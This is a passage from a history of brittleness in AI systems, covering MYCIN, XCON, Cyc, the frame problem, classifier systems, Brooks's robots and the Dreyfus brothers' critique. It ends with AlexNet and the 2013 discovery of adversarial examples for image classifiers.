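| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

A score of 65% was not low given how much the experts disagreed. In one case, most evaluators agreed with MYCIN's choice of drugs for tuberculosis, but two rated it unacceptable. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many or most of the evaluators wanted two drugs. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every organism, but they did so by prescribing heavily, giving two or three drugs in eight cases. In six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

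The trial shows that a program with a few hundred rules could match specialists on hard cases. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty specialist was only two ratings out of 80, too small to show that it was better than he was. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small number, but also reported wider testing on several hundred.

The trial could not reveal brittleness, however, because every patient had infectious meningitis. People had already decided that each case belonged to MYCIN's domain and summarised the relevant facts. The cases varied somewhat within that domain, and MYCIN handled the variation well. In one case a purple rash helped it to identify the likely organism, but Yu and colleagues noted that the patient's age and spinal fluid would have led it to recommend treating that organism even if the doctor had overlooked the rash.

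### Why MYCIN failed on cholera

MYCIN recommended only tetracycline for the cholera patient, whose disease was outside the program's domain. A likely reason for the failure is MYCIN's limited ontology, the set of things it could have information about. According to McCarthy, this included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

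MYCIN had an entry for the cholera bacterium and could find a drug that kills it. But cholera kills by dehydration, sometimes within hours, and the urgent treatment is to replace the lost fluid. MYCIN had no way to represent a patient dying, so its rules could not check whether the patient would live long enough for the antibiotic to work.

The reply "unrecognized response" had the same cause. Researchers identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so its name was not in the program's vocabulary. The fixed vocabulary gave a useful warning here because the program could check whether a name was on its list. With cholera, the program recognized every word the doctor typed but lacked a consideration it needed, and checking words against a list could not detect that. SHRDLU had the same weakness when it accepted the word "own" without any information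 about what owners can do.

Even patients were not really part of MYCIN's ontology. The program asked many questions about the current patient, but it had no variable that could represent different patients, so it could not compare them. McCarthy pointed out that this would make it difficult to modify MYCIN to learn from its experience.

A programmer could have fixed the cholera case with a single rule about replacing fluids, but would have had to anticipate every other disease that kills faster than its cure works and add a rule for each. To handle such cases in general, a program would need to represent how a disease harms the body and how a treatment prevents the harm. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that MYCIN had no model of either. They called it a "shallow" system because most of its chains of reasoning were short and did not start from the principles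 of medicine.

The program's rules also left out the reasons behind them, a problem William Clancey analysed in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One rule advised against tetracycline for children under eight but did not include the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. A doctor who knows this will still prescribe it if nothing else would save the child's life, but a program that has only the rule has no basis for making that exception. Clancey argued that stating such reasons explicitly would make the system easier to understand and change.

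The rules also did not mark which associations were causal and which were coincidental. Buchanan and Shortliffe gave the example of a hospital where E. coli had infected proportionally more left-handed people than right-handed ones. A rule could record this in the same form as the fact that streptomycin can cause deafness. The first association would probably disappear at another hospital and the second would not, but nothing in the rules would indicate the difference.

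The danger depended on the user. McCarthy thought that a physician would presumably know to treat the cholera patient's diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. When he asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors, some said yes, provided that someone kept it up to date. Others considered it unusable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second group had partly picked up programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots. A competent doctor would supply the common sense that MYCIN lacked, so its absence might do little harm.

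### What the builders said about its limits

The people who built these systems acknowledged the problem. Buchanan's 1981 table of the state of the art listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" as a characteristic of expert systems. He wrote that the programs gave little guidance on whether a new problem was suitable for them.

He also explained why nobody could simply make the domain larger. Donald Michie estimated that his system, AL/X, grew by about two rules a week once his group had found and corrected the errors, and Buchanan thought MYCIN's rate was comparable. At that rate, one team would need more than 9,000 years to write a million statements. A thousand teams could in theory finish in ten, but Buchanan doubted that even a few experts could share the work easily. Their rules would conflict in ways too subtle for a program or its builders to notice, so each project needed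 one expert to control which rules were added.

INTERNIST, a program for diagnosing diseases in general internal medicine, was the most ambitious exception. It covered about 500 diagnoses, roughly 30% of the field. Jack Myers, a leading physician, and several colleagues and students had worked for more than ten years to reach that coverage, and they had kept the knowledge of each disease fairly shallow to cover so many.

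Buchanan and Shortliffe recommended MYCIN's approach only for problems that builders could define in a "closed world", where a reasonably small vocabulary covers everything a user might need to describe. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik gave companies similar advice. They wrote that a suitable task takes an expert an hour or two. They warned against tasks that depend on common sense, which they called a "tar pit", and tasks that require a program to understand ordinary language, complicated spatial arrangements or people's intentions.

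This advice was sensible, but it avoided brittleness rather than curing it. It also ruled out much of what people do at work. Some systems reasoned from deeper principles. SOPHIE, for example, could work out how an electronic device should behave and use that to find a faulty part. Bobrow and colleagues considered such systems too slow for large practical problems on the computers of 1986, so companies mostly built shallow ones.

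### R1/XCON and the cost of upkeep

The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, built for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold VAX minicomputers. Customers chose from a long list of components, and their orders often left out something essential or combined parts that wouldn't work together. DEC's technical editors had to correct each order and explain how to assemble the machine. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the task in 1978, after three attempts to automate it with conventional programs had failed. He called his program R1, and DEC renamed it.

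A typical VAX contained about 90 components. McDermott reported in *The Formative Years* that XCON drew diagrams showing how they fitted together. Unlike MYCIN, it worked forwards, applying rules to what it had placed so far to determine the next step, such as putting a circuit board in a particular slot. DEC had used the program regularly since January 1980.

The prototype had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. It made mistakes, and DEC almost cancelled the project three times because managers expected an expert system to be an expert from the start. According to Polit's *R1 and Beyond*, DEC's engineers took about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, to learn to maintain the system. Most of them had little experience of AI, and none knew the language McDermott's group had used. DEC later set up a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

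XCON had about 1,000 rules by the time DEC's staff took over, and later 2,500. Bobrow and colleagues (1986) gave a figure of about 3,500. By 1987 it had 6,200, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of them changed every year. That is around 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week, thirty times the rate at which Michie's system grew.

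Bobrow and colleagues analysed 2,500 of the added rules. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the task, for example to the layout of cables. The other half refined the program's knowledge of its original job. XCON therefore needed roughly 1,250 more rules to do that job properly, considerably more than the entire prototype contained. Even this narrow, well-defined domain had far more exceptions than XCON's builders had found at the start.

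Changes in the products caused much of the later work. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year. A rule about which boards fit in a cabinet is correct until DEC redesigns the cabinet. This is a case of concept shift, since the order may look the same as before while the correct configuration has changed. No one can tell from the old rule alone that it is out of date.

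DEC therefore relied on people to discover the failures. A group at the company monitored problems users reported and sorted them by cause, such as a wrong description of a part or a missing rule. Each kind of error had a person responsible for correcting it. This worked partly because DEC had to build the machines, so a missing cable would soon become obvious on the factory floor. A doctor, by contrast, may never find out that a different drug would have worked better.

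The growing number of rules also made XCON harder to change. 750 rules form about 281,000 pairs that could conflict, and 6,200 rules form more than 19 million. Most pairs in XCON would never have affected each other, so these figures overstate the difficulty, but a programmer still had to know which pairs did. Soloway and colleagues found that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly difficult to change. DEC responded by developing RIME, a language meant to make rules easier to maintain, and began rewriting XCON in it.

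In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Edward Feigenbaum put the cost of maintaining XCON at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and co-founder of two expert-system companies, was recalling a figure from three decades earlier. But XCON saved DEC far more than that, an estimated $25 million a year according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which also reports that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95% to 98%.

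XCON is therefore good evidence that hand-written rules could overcome known failures within a narrow domain, as long as a company was willing to pay for new rules. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen failures, because DEC kept adding to the program's knowledge by noticing orders that had gone wrong. The upkeep would have been a poor investment for a company that handled fewer orders or sold cheaper products.

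### Did brittleness end the boom?

Investment in expert systems was about $1 billion a year in 1985, according to Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*. The boom was over by the early 1990s. In the usual account, which Senator broadly shares, customers found that the systems were brittle, lacked common sense, could not learn and cost too much to build and maintain. Funding then fell, and the field entered an "AI winter".

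*Early Expert Systems* (Gill, 1995) points to a different explanation, based on a follow-up of commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. Gill traced many of the systems by telephone and collected detailed information on each. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were thriving. The main causes of the losses were managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, or the company changed its priorities or struggled to move from development to maintenance. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not seem to explain the losses.

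This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against the view that companies tried expert systems and found that they didn't work. But a catalogue of commercial applications would have left out many projects that failed before anyone could use them, some of which may have failed because of brittleness. A survival rate of one third over five years is also hard to judge without knowing what share of ordinary business programs of the same age survived.

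The managerial causes also partly overlap with brittleness. A system that cannot adapt to new cases depends on people who know how to change its rules, so it becomes hard to maintain when they leave. DEC could train replacements for nine months at a time, but few other companies had as much to gain. Likewise, "lack of acceptance" may mean that users disliked a new screen or that they had seen the program make foolish mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues had already warned in 1986 that some projects ended abruptly when companies realized too late what upkeep would cost.

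Some systems, however, were abandoned for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. Xerox built a prototype called DARN to diagnose faults in a disk unit, a job that took up 30% to 50% of a repair group's resources. Work on it stopped for three months. By the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the troublesome unit with one that had a single, easily exchanged circuit board, so nobody needed the program.

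MYCIN was never used on hospital wards. Its builders had intended to test it there, but they retired its knowledge base of infectious diseases in 1978, despite its good results, because they had learned how difficult it was to introduce such a program into clinical practice. Senator adds that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so even a perfect diagnostic program would not have saved much time.

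Many expert systems were written in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run it. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had far more customers and soon overtook these machines. This competition would have ruined the makers of Lisp machines even if expert systems had been reliable, but it can't explain the whole decline. Paul Harmon, who had written a newsletter on the industry, told the Computer History Museum meeting that demand for tools on personal computers and mainframes faded at about the same time.

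The pioneers at that meeting disagreed about what had gone wrong. Feigenbaum recalled that when he asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to the United States, the man replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Harmon thought there had never been a large market. Others blamed poor chief executives, government money that had created a false impression of demand, and tools so complicated that customers switched off their best features. Feigenbaum also said corporate computing departments had been resistant. A manager at Shell thought he was crazy to propose installing Lisp on the company's main computer.

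Most of these people had founded or run the companies concerned, which gave them a reason to prefer explanations other than a flaw in the technology. They could also point to successes. Denny Brown of Teknowledge remembered a program that looked for fraud at car dealerships financed by General Motors. Shortly before the program's first trial, one dealership went bankrupt at a cost of $8 million. When the company ran the program on that dealership's earlier accounts, the program detected the problem well before the collapse. But Brown added that building such systems had taken Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI. That made the systems hard to sell in large numbers, however good their advice was.

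The technology's later history helps to separate these explanations. Business software continued to use rules. Database companies added them to their products, and banks and government agencies used programs descended from expert systems to apply their procedures. Harmon observed that the knowledge for such "business rules" was easy to collect because it was already in rulebooks and manuals. Feigenbaum mentioned an inexpensive app that gave advice on divorce.

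Rule-based systems later succeeded most in domains where people had already written the rules and largely settled which cases they covered. A regulation, for example, lists the cases it covers, and an official can decide what to do about the rest. Medicine is more open, because a new disease can appear before anyone has listed it. If poor management or the price of hardware had been the whole problem, rule-based systems should have recovered equally well in both kinds of domain. Their uneven recovery suggests that brittleness did limit the market, even if it was rarely the immediate reason for switching a system off.

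Bobrow and colleagues had told companies to avoid the problem of common sense because they could get stuck on it. Douglas Lenat, another of the pioneers at the 2018 meeting, had deliberately taken on that problem in 1984, when he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense knowledge by hand.

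## Common sense, learning and robots as remedies, 1969 to 2006

Lenat agreed with McCarthy that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, and he saw no way to supply it except by entering it by hand. Other researchers doubted that more facts would be enough. They thought programs needed a better logic for reasoning about change, the ability to learn their own rules, or a body that put them in contact with the world.

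### The plan for Cyc

According to Hiltzik (2001), in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Lenat argued that a program for diagnosing skin diseases would probably answer "measles" if someone described a rusty car to it. This was an illustration rather than a report of a test. The error could happen because the program has rules that link reddish spots to diseases, and no specialist would think of adding a rule that the patient must be alive.

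Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed in *CYC* to give expert systems a base of common-sense facts. When people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on more general knowledge, which is less powerful but applies more widely. Cyc would let programs do the same.

Their main example was a seemingly obvious rule: if a doctor asks a patient "do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. An expert system will apply this rule even when the patient is lying. Its builder can add an exception for things people lie about, but then has to list those things and revise the list as attitudes change. The rule looks complete to human readers only because they already know what doctors, patients and questions are; the program lacks this knowledge and processes the terms as if they were code numbers.

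In Cyc, the builder has to connect each term to a concept already in the system. For example, asking in an interview is a kind of querying, which is a kind of communicating and also involves remembering. Cyc's entries for these general concepts include conditions for success: the listener has to understand, the speaker has to want to communicate, and the memory has to be accurate. The program collects and negates these conditions to produce exceptions that nobody wrote for the rule, such as that the patient misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or didn't want to give it. Other facts help to rank the exceptions. For example, doctors serve patients, so the doctor probably didn't mean to mislead.

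The same method could in principle have handled MYCIN's cholera patient. A general entry for treatment, stating that the patient must survive until the treatment works, would cover every fast-acting disease.

Analogy was supposed to make new knowledge easier to add to Cyc. Someone entering an article on Britannia metal would copy the entry for pewter and change only what differed. Cyc would also use analogies to suggest entries itself. If it had matched bacteria to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons, and it had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, it could propose a medical counterpart. Lenat and colleagues knew that analogies can be useless, such as one between juries and doughnuts because both come in twelves. They also knew that analogies can be dangerous, since a general who treats nuclear weapons like conventional ones may make a fatal mistake.

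They planned to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the knowledge the writers had assumed readers would have. To follow "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened", for instance, a reader has to assume Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. A team of 10 to 50 people would then copy and edit their way through the other 30,000 or so articles. At a paragraph a day, this would take about 150 person-years, and the whole project would last roughly a decade.

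In autumn 1985, each new article still required dozens of new common sense concepts. Lenat's team guessed that after a few thousand articles, the rate would fall to about one new concept for every ten articles. If it didn't, the store of common sense would keep growing and they would need another way to organise it.

### What Cyc achieved

The Cyc project lasted four times as long as planned. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports about a million hand-written entries after the project's first decade. The figures for later years come from Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project.

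| | Size | Effort and cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, 1985 | 30,000 articles | 150 person-years | Lenat and colleagues |
| 1995 | 1 million entries | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2001 | 1.4 million entries | 500 person-years, $50 million | Hiltzik |
| After 40 years | 30 million entries | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Liu |

These counts are only loosely comparable. Whitten (1996), in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, put the mid-1990s total at 400,000 "significant" entries. Lenat considered the exact number misleading, because one generalisation can replace many particular facts. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, and a single rule that occupations rarely overlap saved his team from writing almost a million statements, such as that surgeons are rarely masons.

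A million entries in 100 person-years is about 190 per person per week, far more than the two rules a week that Michie's group had managed with AL/X. But most of Cyc's entries were simple facts. Whitten counted fewer than 30,000 rules for drawing conclusions, or about six per person per week. So Lenat's team made entering facts much faster, but sped up writing rules less.

Vaughan Pratt, the Stanford computer scientist who had failed to get a sensible response from SHRDLU twenty years earlier, tried Cyc for two and a half hours in 1994, supervised by one of its engineers. He was impressed that it could find inconsistencies between databases, but he found gaps in its common-sense knowledge. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Finney, 2001), a mailing-list message, summarised Pratt's report. Cyc had an entry that bread is food but nothing to rule out that bread is a drink. It could connect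 lack of food to hunger and to death by starvation, but not hunger to starvation. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and it had no entry for the colour of the sky. Pratt hardly used the list of harder questions he had brought.

Cyc may have contained some of these facts but been unable to find them. Pratt told Hiltzik that there had been "no mechanism for finding specific facts", a fault that Cyc's programmers later said they had fixed. The test shows that half a million entries still covered a small child's knowledge unevenly, and that a user couldn't tell in advance where the gaps were. It doesn't show that the plan was unworkable, since an unfinished encyclopedia can be expected to lack some facts.

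Cyc did much better in a Pentagon exercise in 1998. The organisers gave each of about a dozen teams 300 pages of technical material to enter into its system, then set complicated questions about strategy. Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project, told Hiltzik that Cyc outscored all the other systems combined. This is good evidence that Cyc could combine facts from a subject its builders had just prepared, but as Finney pointed out, the exercise did not test common sense.

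Lenat had expected that in the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough hand-written knowledge to understand texts and begin learning by reading. In 1995 its translator from English still couldn't handle news articles.

Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and showed the reasoning behind each choice. To build it, developers had to add medical knowledge and a new interface, much as they would have for an expert system. Liu concluded there was still no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and said Cycorp's secrecy made the problem worse.

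### Arguments about size and meaning

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum gave the fullest defence of the strategy in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991). They argued that intelligent behaviour depends mainly on how much a system knows, and that learning gets easier as knowledge grows. People would have to enter facts by hand until the system crossed a threshold, after which it could learn faster by reading. Eventually it would run out of things to read and have to make its own discoveries.

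Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopaedia*. He thought they had jumped from broad intuitions to the details of a program and skipped the difficult questions in between, such as how far the meaning of a statement depends on its use. "It's getting late" may be a remark about the time or a hint that the guests should leave, and a store of context-free sentences would not show which was meant. Smith also doubted that a small team could quickly sort everything in the world into categories, a task on which, he wrote, others "spend lives".

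The philosopher Jack Copeland found examples of the haste Smith had complained about. In *CYC*, he reported that the system treated a substance such as gold as the set of all its instances, including every nugget, ring and gold tooth. If all the gold in the universe vanished except Copeland's gold teeth, the substance gold would be identical to the set of those teeth. The definition also fails to support ordinary reasoning. Gold is valuable, so Copeland's belt buckle would have been valuable if it had been gold. But this doesn't follow from any fact about the set of existing gold objects. Copeland predicted that such mistakes would do more damage as Cyc grew. Pratt's session neither confirms nor refutes this, since the failures he met came from missing facts or poor retrieval.

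Contradictions were a more practical worry. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, and Copeland showed that Cyc could derive one in three steps at most. Lenat's team divided Cyc's knowledge into hundreds of contexts, so that Dracula could be a vampire in fiction although there are no vampires in fact. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared the divided knowledge base to a large building on independent supports, which can survive local damage. Copeland objected that Cyc's purpose was to let knowledge from one field help in another. The links between contexts that this requires can also spread false statements.

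Roger Schank, who had led a group at Yale that wrote programs to read news stories, agreed with Lenat that size mattered, but for a different reason. *Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991) argued that the real test of an AI program is whether it scales up from a few examples to many. SHRDLU had worked on 31 examples, and Schank pointed out that anyone could match 31 sentences to 31 responses in a day. The program was therefore interesting only if its method would work on sentences its author hadn't tried. Schank had thought at the time that it wouldn't.

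Schank's own experience supported his view. FRUMP, a program from his laboratory that extracted the gist of news stories, covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on roughly 75% of the stories within them. The Defense Department wanted to use it, so Schank hired people to add more knowledge. After a year it was only slightly more robust. Banks did use a later program, ATRANS, to read messages about international bank transfers. It had taken about thirty person-years to build, on top of the earlier research, and its programmers complained that they spent their time on abbreviations for bank names.

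Schank's test is useful because it covers cases the builders have not seen, but it requires someone to judge in advance what will scale. He recalled dismissing a colleague's program that recognised the spoken numbers one to ten by comparing each sound with ten stored patterns, because a general version would need hundreds of thousands of patterns. By 1991 he conceded that a computer might store a pattern for every English word. A system can also grow in one respect without improving in another. Cyc had grown to about half a million entries by the time of Pratt's test, but it had no entry for the colour of the sky.

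### The frame problem and the qualification problem

Even a complete set of facts has to be updated when something happens. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. They considered a man who looks up a number in a telephone book and then makes a call. To prove that his plan will work, a program has to show that he still has a telephone after looking up the number. In ordinary logic this doesn't follow from a description of looking up numbers, so somebody has to state it.

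A program with 10 actions and 20 properties may need such a statement for almost every pair, or up to

10 × 20 = 200

statements about what does not change. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties the limit is 100,000. STRIPS avoided this by leaving every unmentioned fact as it was, but that was a procedure for updating a list. Logicians wanted a general principle that would also let a program reason about the past, or from incomplete information.

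An obvious candidate is the principle that things stay as they are unless something abnormal happens. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1986 that this is not enough. In Copeland's version of their example, an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. Everyone expects her to die, and her death is one exception to things staying as they are. But another story also has only one exception, in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Freda survives. The principle gives no reason to prefer the first story.

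Ramanathan Guha, Lenat's main collaborator on this part of Cyc, suggested that the program choose the story with the fewest changes that had no known kind of cause. Freda's death has a known kind of cause, since shooting causes death, but the gun becoming empty does not. Copeland replied that this works only as long as Cyc lacks the fact that a person can empty a gun by taking out the bullets. Adding this piece of common sense gives both changes a known kind of cause, so the program again cannot choose between the stories.

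Raymond Reiter published a better solution in 1991, building on work by several others. It uses one statement for each property f:

f holds after an action ⇔ the action makes f true, or f held before and the action does not make it false

A gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action neither fired nor unloaded it. Waiting does neither, so the gun stays loaded and Freda dies. The program in the earlier example now needs 20 such statements instead of up to 200. Other logicians found different solutions, and by the late 1990s logicians could handle most of the standard puzzles. But Reiter's method requires the builder to list everything that can change each property, which is reasonable for a puzzle about a gun but much less so for a kitchen.

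McCarthy called a related difficulty with the conditions for an action the "qualification problem". Turning the key starts a car if there is fuel, the battery works and there is no potato in the exhaust pipe, but the list of conditions has no natural end. Lenat and colleagues had found the same problem in their interview example. They could always examine a step more closely and find another way for it to fail, such as the patient being deaf or the room being noisy.

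Logicians could also express this compactly with a default rule, under which the car will start unless something is abnormal. A program using the rule withdraws that conclusion if it learns that there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. But the rule doesn't determine when to look in the pipe. Drivers can't check for every conceivable obstacle before leaving home, but they do need to check some things, such as the fuel level.

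The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the point in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about the turning of the wagon's wheels, when the bomb goes off. They design a third to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits outside the room identifying thousands of them so that it can ignore each one.

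The remaining problem was judging relevance. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that this is especially hard because almost any fact can be relevant to any other, so a program can't search only its facts about batteries. Lenat's team faced this problem in practice. He wrote that they "gave up completeness of inference" in exchange for speed and a more expressive language, so Cyc could fail to draw a conclusion that followed from its own entries. People judge relevance well enough to drive cars and run kitchens, so the difficulty is more likely a limit of methods that search explicit statements than of all systems.

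### Holland's competing rules

John Holland of the University of Michigan blamed brittleness on the way people built expert systems, with rules that came from outside and changed only when somebody edited them. In *Escaping Brittleness* (1986), he proposed what he called classifier systems, which would invent rules, test them and keep the useful ones.

A classifier system receives its input as a string of ones and zeros, each recording whether some feature is present. A rule has a condition and an action. The condition can contain the symbol #, which matches either digit, so 1#0 matches both 100 and 110. When several rules match at once, they compete by bidding. A rule bids more if it has earned more in the past and if its condition is more specific. General rules therefore act as defaults, and specific ones outbid them in exceptional cases. This resembles the fallback in Cyc, except that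 nobody has to write the rules.

When success depends on a chain of actions, the system has to reward the early steps as well as the last. In Holland's scheme, each winning rule pays its bid to the rule that set up its opportunity. Suppose every rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and the last rule in the chain earns a reward of 50. On the first run, the last rule pays 10 and receives 50, so its strength rises to 140. On the next run it pays 14, and its strength rises to 176. Its strength levels off at 500, where its payment equals the reward. By then the rule before it also receives 50 on each run, so credit moves back along the chain one rule at a time.

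New rules come from a genetic algorithm, a procedure loosely modelled on breeding. It selects pairs of strong rules, cuts their conditions at the same point and swaps the ends. Cutting 11## and ##00 in the middle, for example, produces 1100, which is more specific than either parent, and ####, which matches everything. Occasional random changes add variety, and the offspring replace weak rules. With 20 features there are almost 3.5 billion possible conditions, so a system can't try them all. Holland thought good rules would contain parts worth recombining.

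Classifier systems did learn useful things. David Goldberg, one of Holland's students, had already used one in 1983 to control a simulated gas pipeline and detect leaks. Stewart Wilson's learned to find food in a simulated landscape. But long chains of rules were hard to build and easily fell apart, and bad generalisations could crowd out good rules. For example, a rule that earns 1,000 half the time and nothing the other half averages 500, so it can outbid a rule that always earns 300, even in situations where the first rule earns nothing.

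Wilson's XCS, introduced in 1995, corrected this by breeding from the rules that predicted their rewards most accurately instead of those that earned the most. It could solve logical puzzles with 20 binary inputs, which have more than a million possible cases, after seeing only a fraction of them. It therefore generalised to unseen cases, though all the cases followed the same fixed rule.

Holland's approach meant that nobody had to anticipate every rule. But the builder still chose the features, and breeding rules can't produce a condition about a feature that the input doesn't record. A classifier system with no input for whether the patient is alive would be no better at diagnosing the rusty car than the expert system. It would also need many rewarded attempts to correct a mistake, which is acceptable in a simulated pipeline but not on a hospital ward. In the 1980s and 1990s, nobody got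 such a system to learn everyday knowledge nearly as broad as Lenat wanted.

### Brooks and robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, the critic of simulated blocks, thought that the central description of the world was the problem. A conventional robot used its sensors to build a model, planned with it and then carried out the plan. An error in the model spoiled the plan and the actions based on it, and the model went out of date as soon as somebody moved a chair. Brooks argued that a robot should look again instead, because the world is "its own best model".

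From 1986 Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT out of layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could work by itself. The lowest layer of his first robot, Allen, kept it away from obstacles. Another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but if a higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles.

Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory in the late 1980s, collected empty drink cans from offices. None of its parts kept a record of the whole task. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started a reach when they stopped in front of a can. The fingers closed when something came between them. If a person put a can in the hand, the robot would grasp it and carry it away, although no one had written a plan for that. A robot with a central plan might have kept reaching for the original can.

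This makes the robot more robust and deals with one part of the frame problem, since a robot with no stored description has none to update. David Kirsh's main objection, in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), was that much of what people do depends on things they can't currently sense, such as a meeting next week or what would happen if they took another route. A robot can't get this information from its sensors, however often it checks them. Brooks had pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce insects than to get from insects to people, and inferred that the later steps might be relatively easy. But the time evolution took is weak evidence of how hard a step is for engineers, who work differently.

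Later robots combined the two approaches. Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that Brooks's company iRobot began selling in 2002, covered a floor without a map by spiralling, following walls and turning away from obstacles. It was cheap and coped with rearranged furniture, but it went over some areas repeatedly. In 2015 iRobot added a model that built a map with a camera and cleaned in rows.

A desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005 is stronger evidence for models. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, drove 132 miles in just under seven hours. No vehicle had covered eight miles in the previous year's race. Stanley constantly rebuilt a map of the ground ahead from laser measurements, allowing for errors in them, and used ground it had already judged safe to learn what safe ground looked like to its camera. Brooks was right that a robot has to keep checking the world, but Stanley did this by correcting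 a model rather than doing without one. The race was still a narrow domain, because the organisers supplied the route and kept other traffic off it.

### The Dreyfus brothers on skill

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an expert on mathematical methods of decision-making, objected to rules altogether. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they argued that people use rules mainly when they are beginners. A new driver changes gear at a speed the instructor specified. With experience she responds to the sound of the engine, then to whole situations, and eventually she slows down for a bend without choosing to or being able to say why. When an interviewer presses an expert for rules, the expert recalls the ones he learned as a beginner, so they argued that a program built from those rules could become competent but not expert.

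As evidence, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan add numbers read out about once a second while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own, and the brothers inferred that he could not have been consciously analysing the positions. The result is suggestive, but the test involved only one player, and a process can follow rules without being conscious.

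MYCIN's results in 1979 are awkward for the Dreyfuses' argument, since a program made of rules had matched specialists on difficult cases. They made an exception for tasks such as configuring computers, in which even experienced people have to calculate, but treating meningitis is hard to put in that category. Their argument suffered another setback in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue showed that a machine need not acquire a skill the way people do, although it could not apply that skill outside chess.

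Based on his chess experiments, Herbert Simon offered a simpler account of intuition, in which an expert recognises a familiar pattern and remembers how to respond. If he was right, skill is a very large collection of pattern-and-response pairs, which a computer could store. The Dreyfuses could answer that somebody still has to specify the patterns, and that experts can't describe them. So the disagreement is about whether a program can learn the patterns without being given a description.

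Neural networks adjust the strengths of connections between simple units until they give the right outputs for a set of examples. The brothers acknowledged in 1988 that such networks might escape their objection to rules. But any set of examples is consistent with many generalisations, they argued, and a network might settle on one that no person would consider sensible. They suspected that a network would require much of the brain's structure, and perhaps human needs and a human body, to generalise as people do.

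## Image classifiers, Go programs and deployed systems, 2012 to 2026

The Dreyfus brothers' suspicion about neural networks became testable once the networks worked well. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet competition. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, without writing any rules about what a leopard or a container ship looks like. The training procedure adjusted the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, a little at a time to reduce its errors. Each entry could make five guesses per picture. AlexNet missed the right label on about 15% of the test pictures, and the runner-up missed it on 26%.

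Learning from examples avoided the difficulty that had slowed Cyc and the expert systems, since nobody had to write down what an expert or a child knows. But a photograph labelled "leopard" doesn't indicate which of its features make the animal a leopard. A network can reduce its errors by using any feature that correlates with the label, including ones that people would never use or can't see.

### Changes too small to see

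One of AlexNet's builders, Ilya Sutskever, soon helped to find a strange weakness in such networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a group that included him, looked for the smallest change r to a picture x that would make a network f give a wrong label l of their choice:

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and his colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it, usually too slightly for a person to notice. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. After they altered one set of photographs this way, AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

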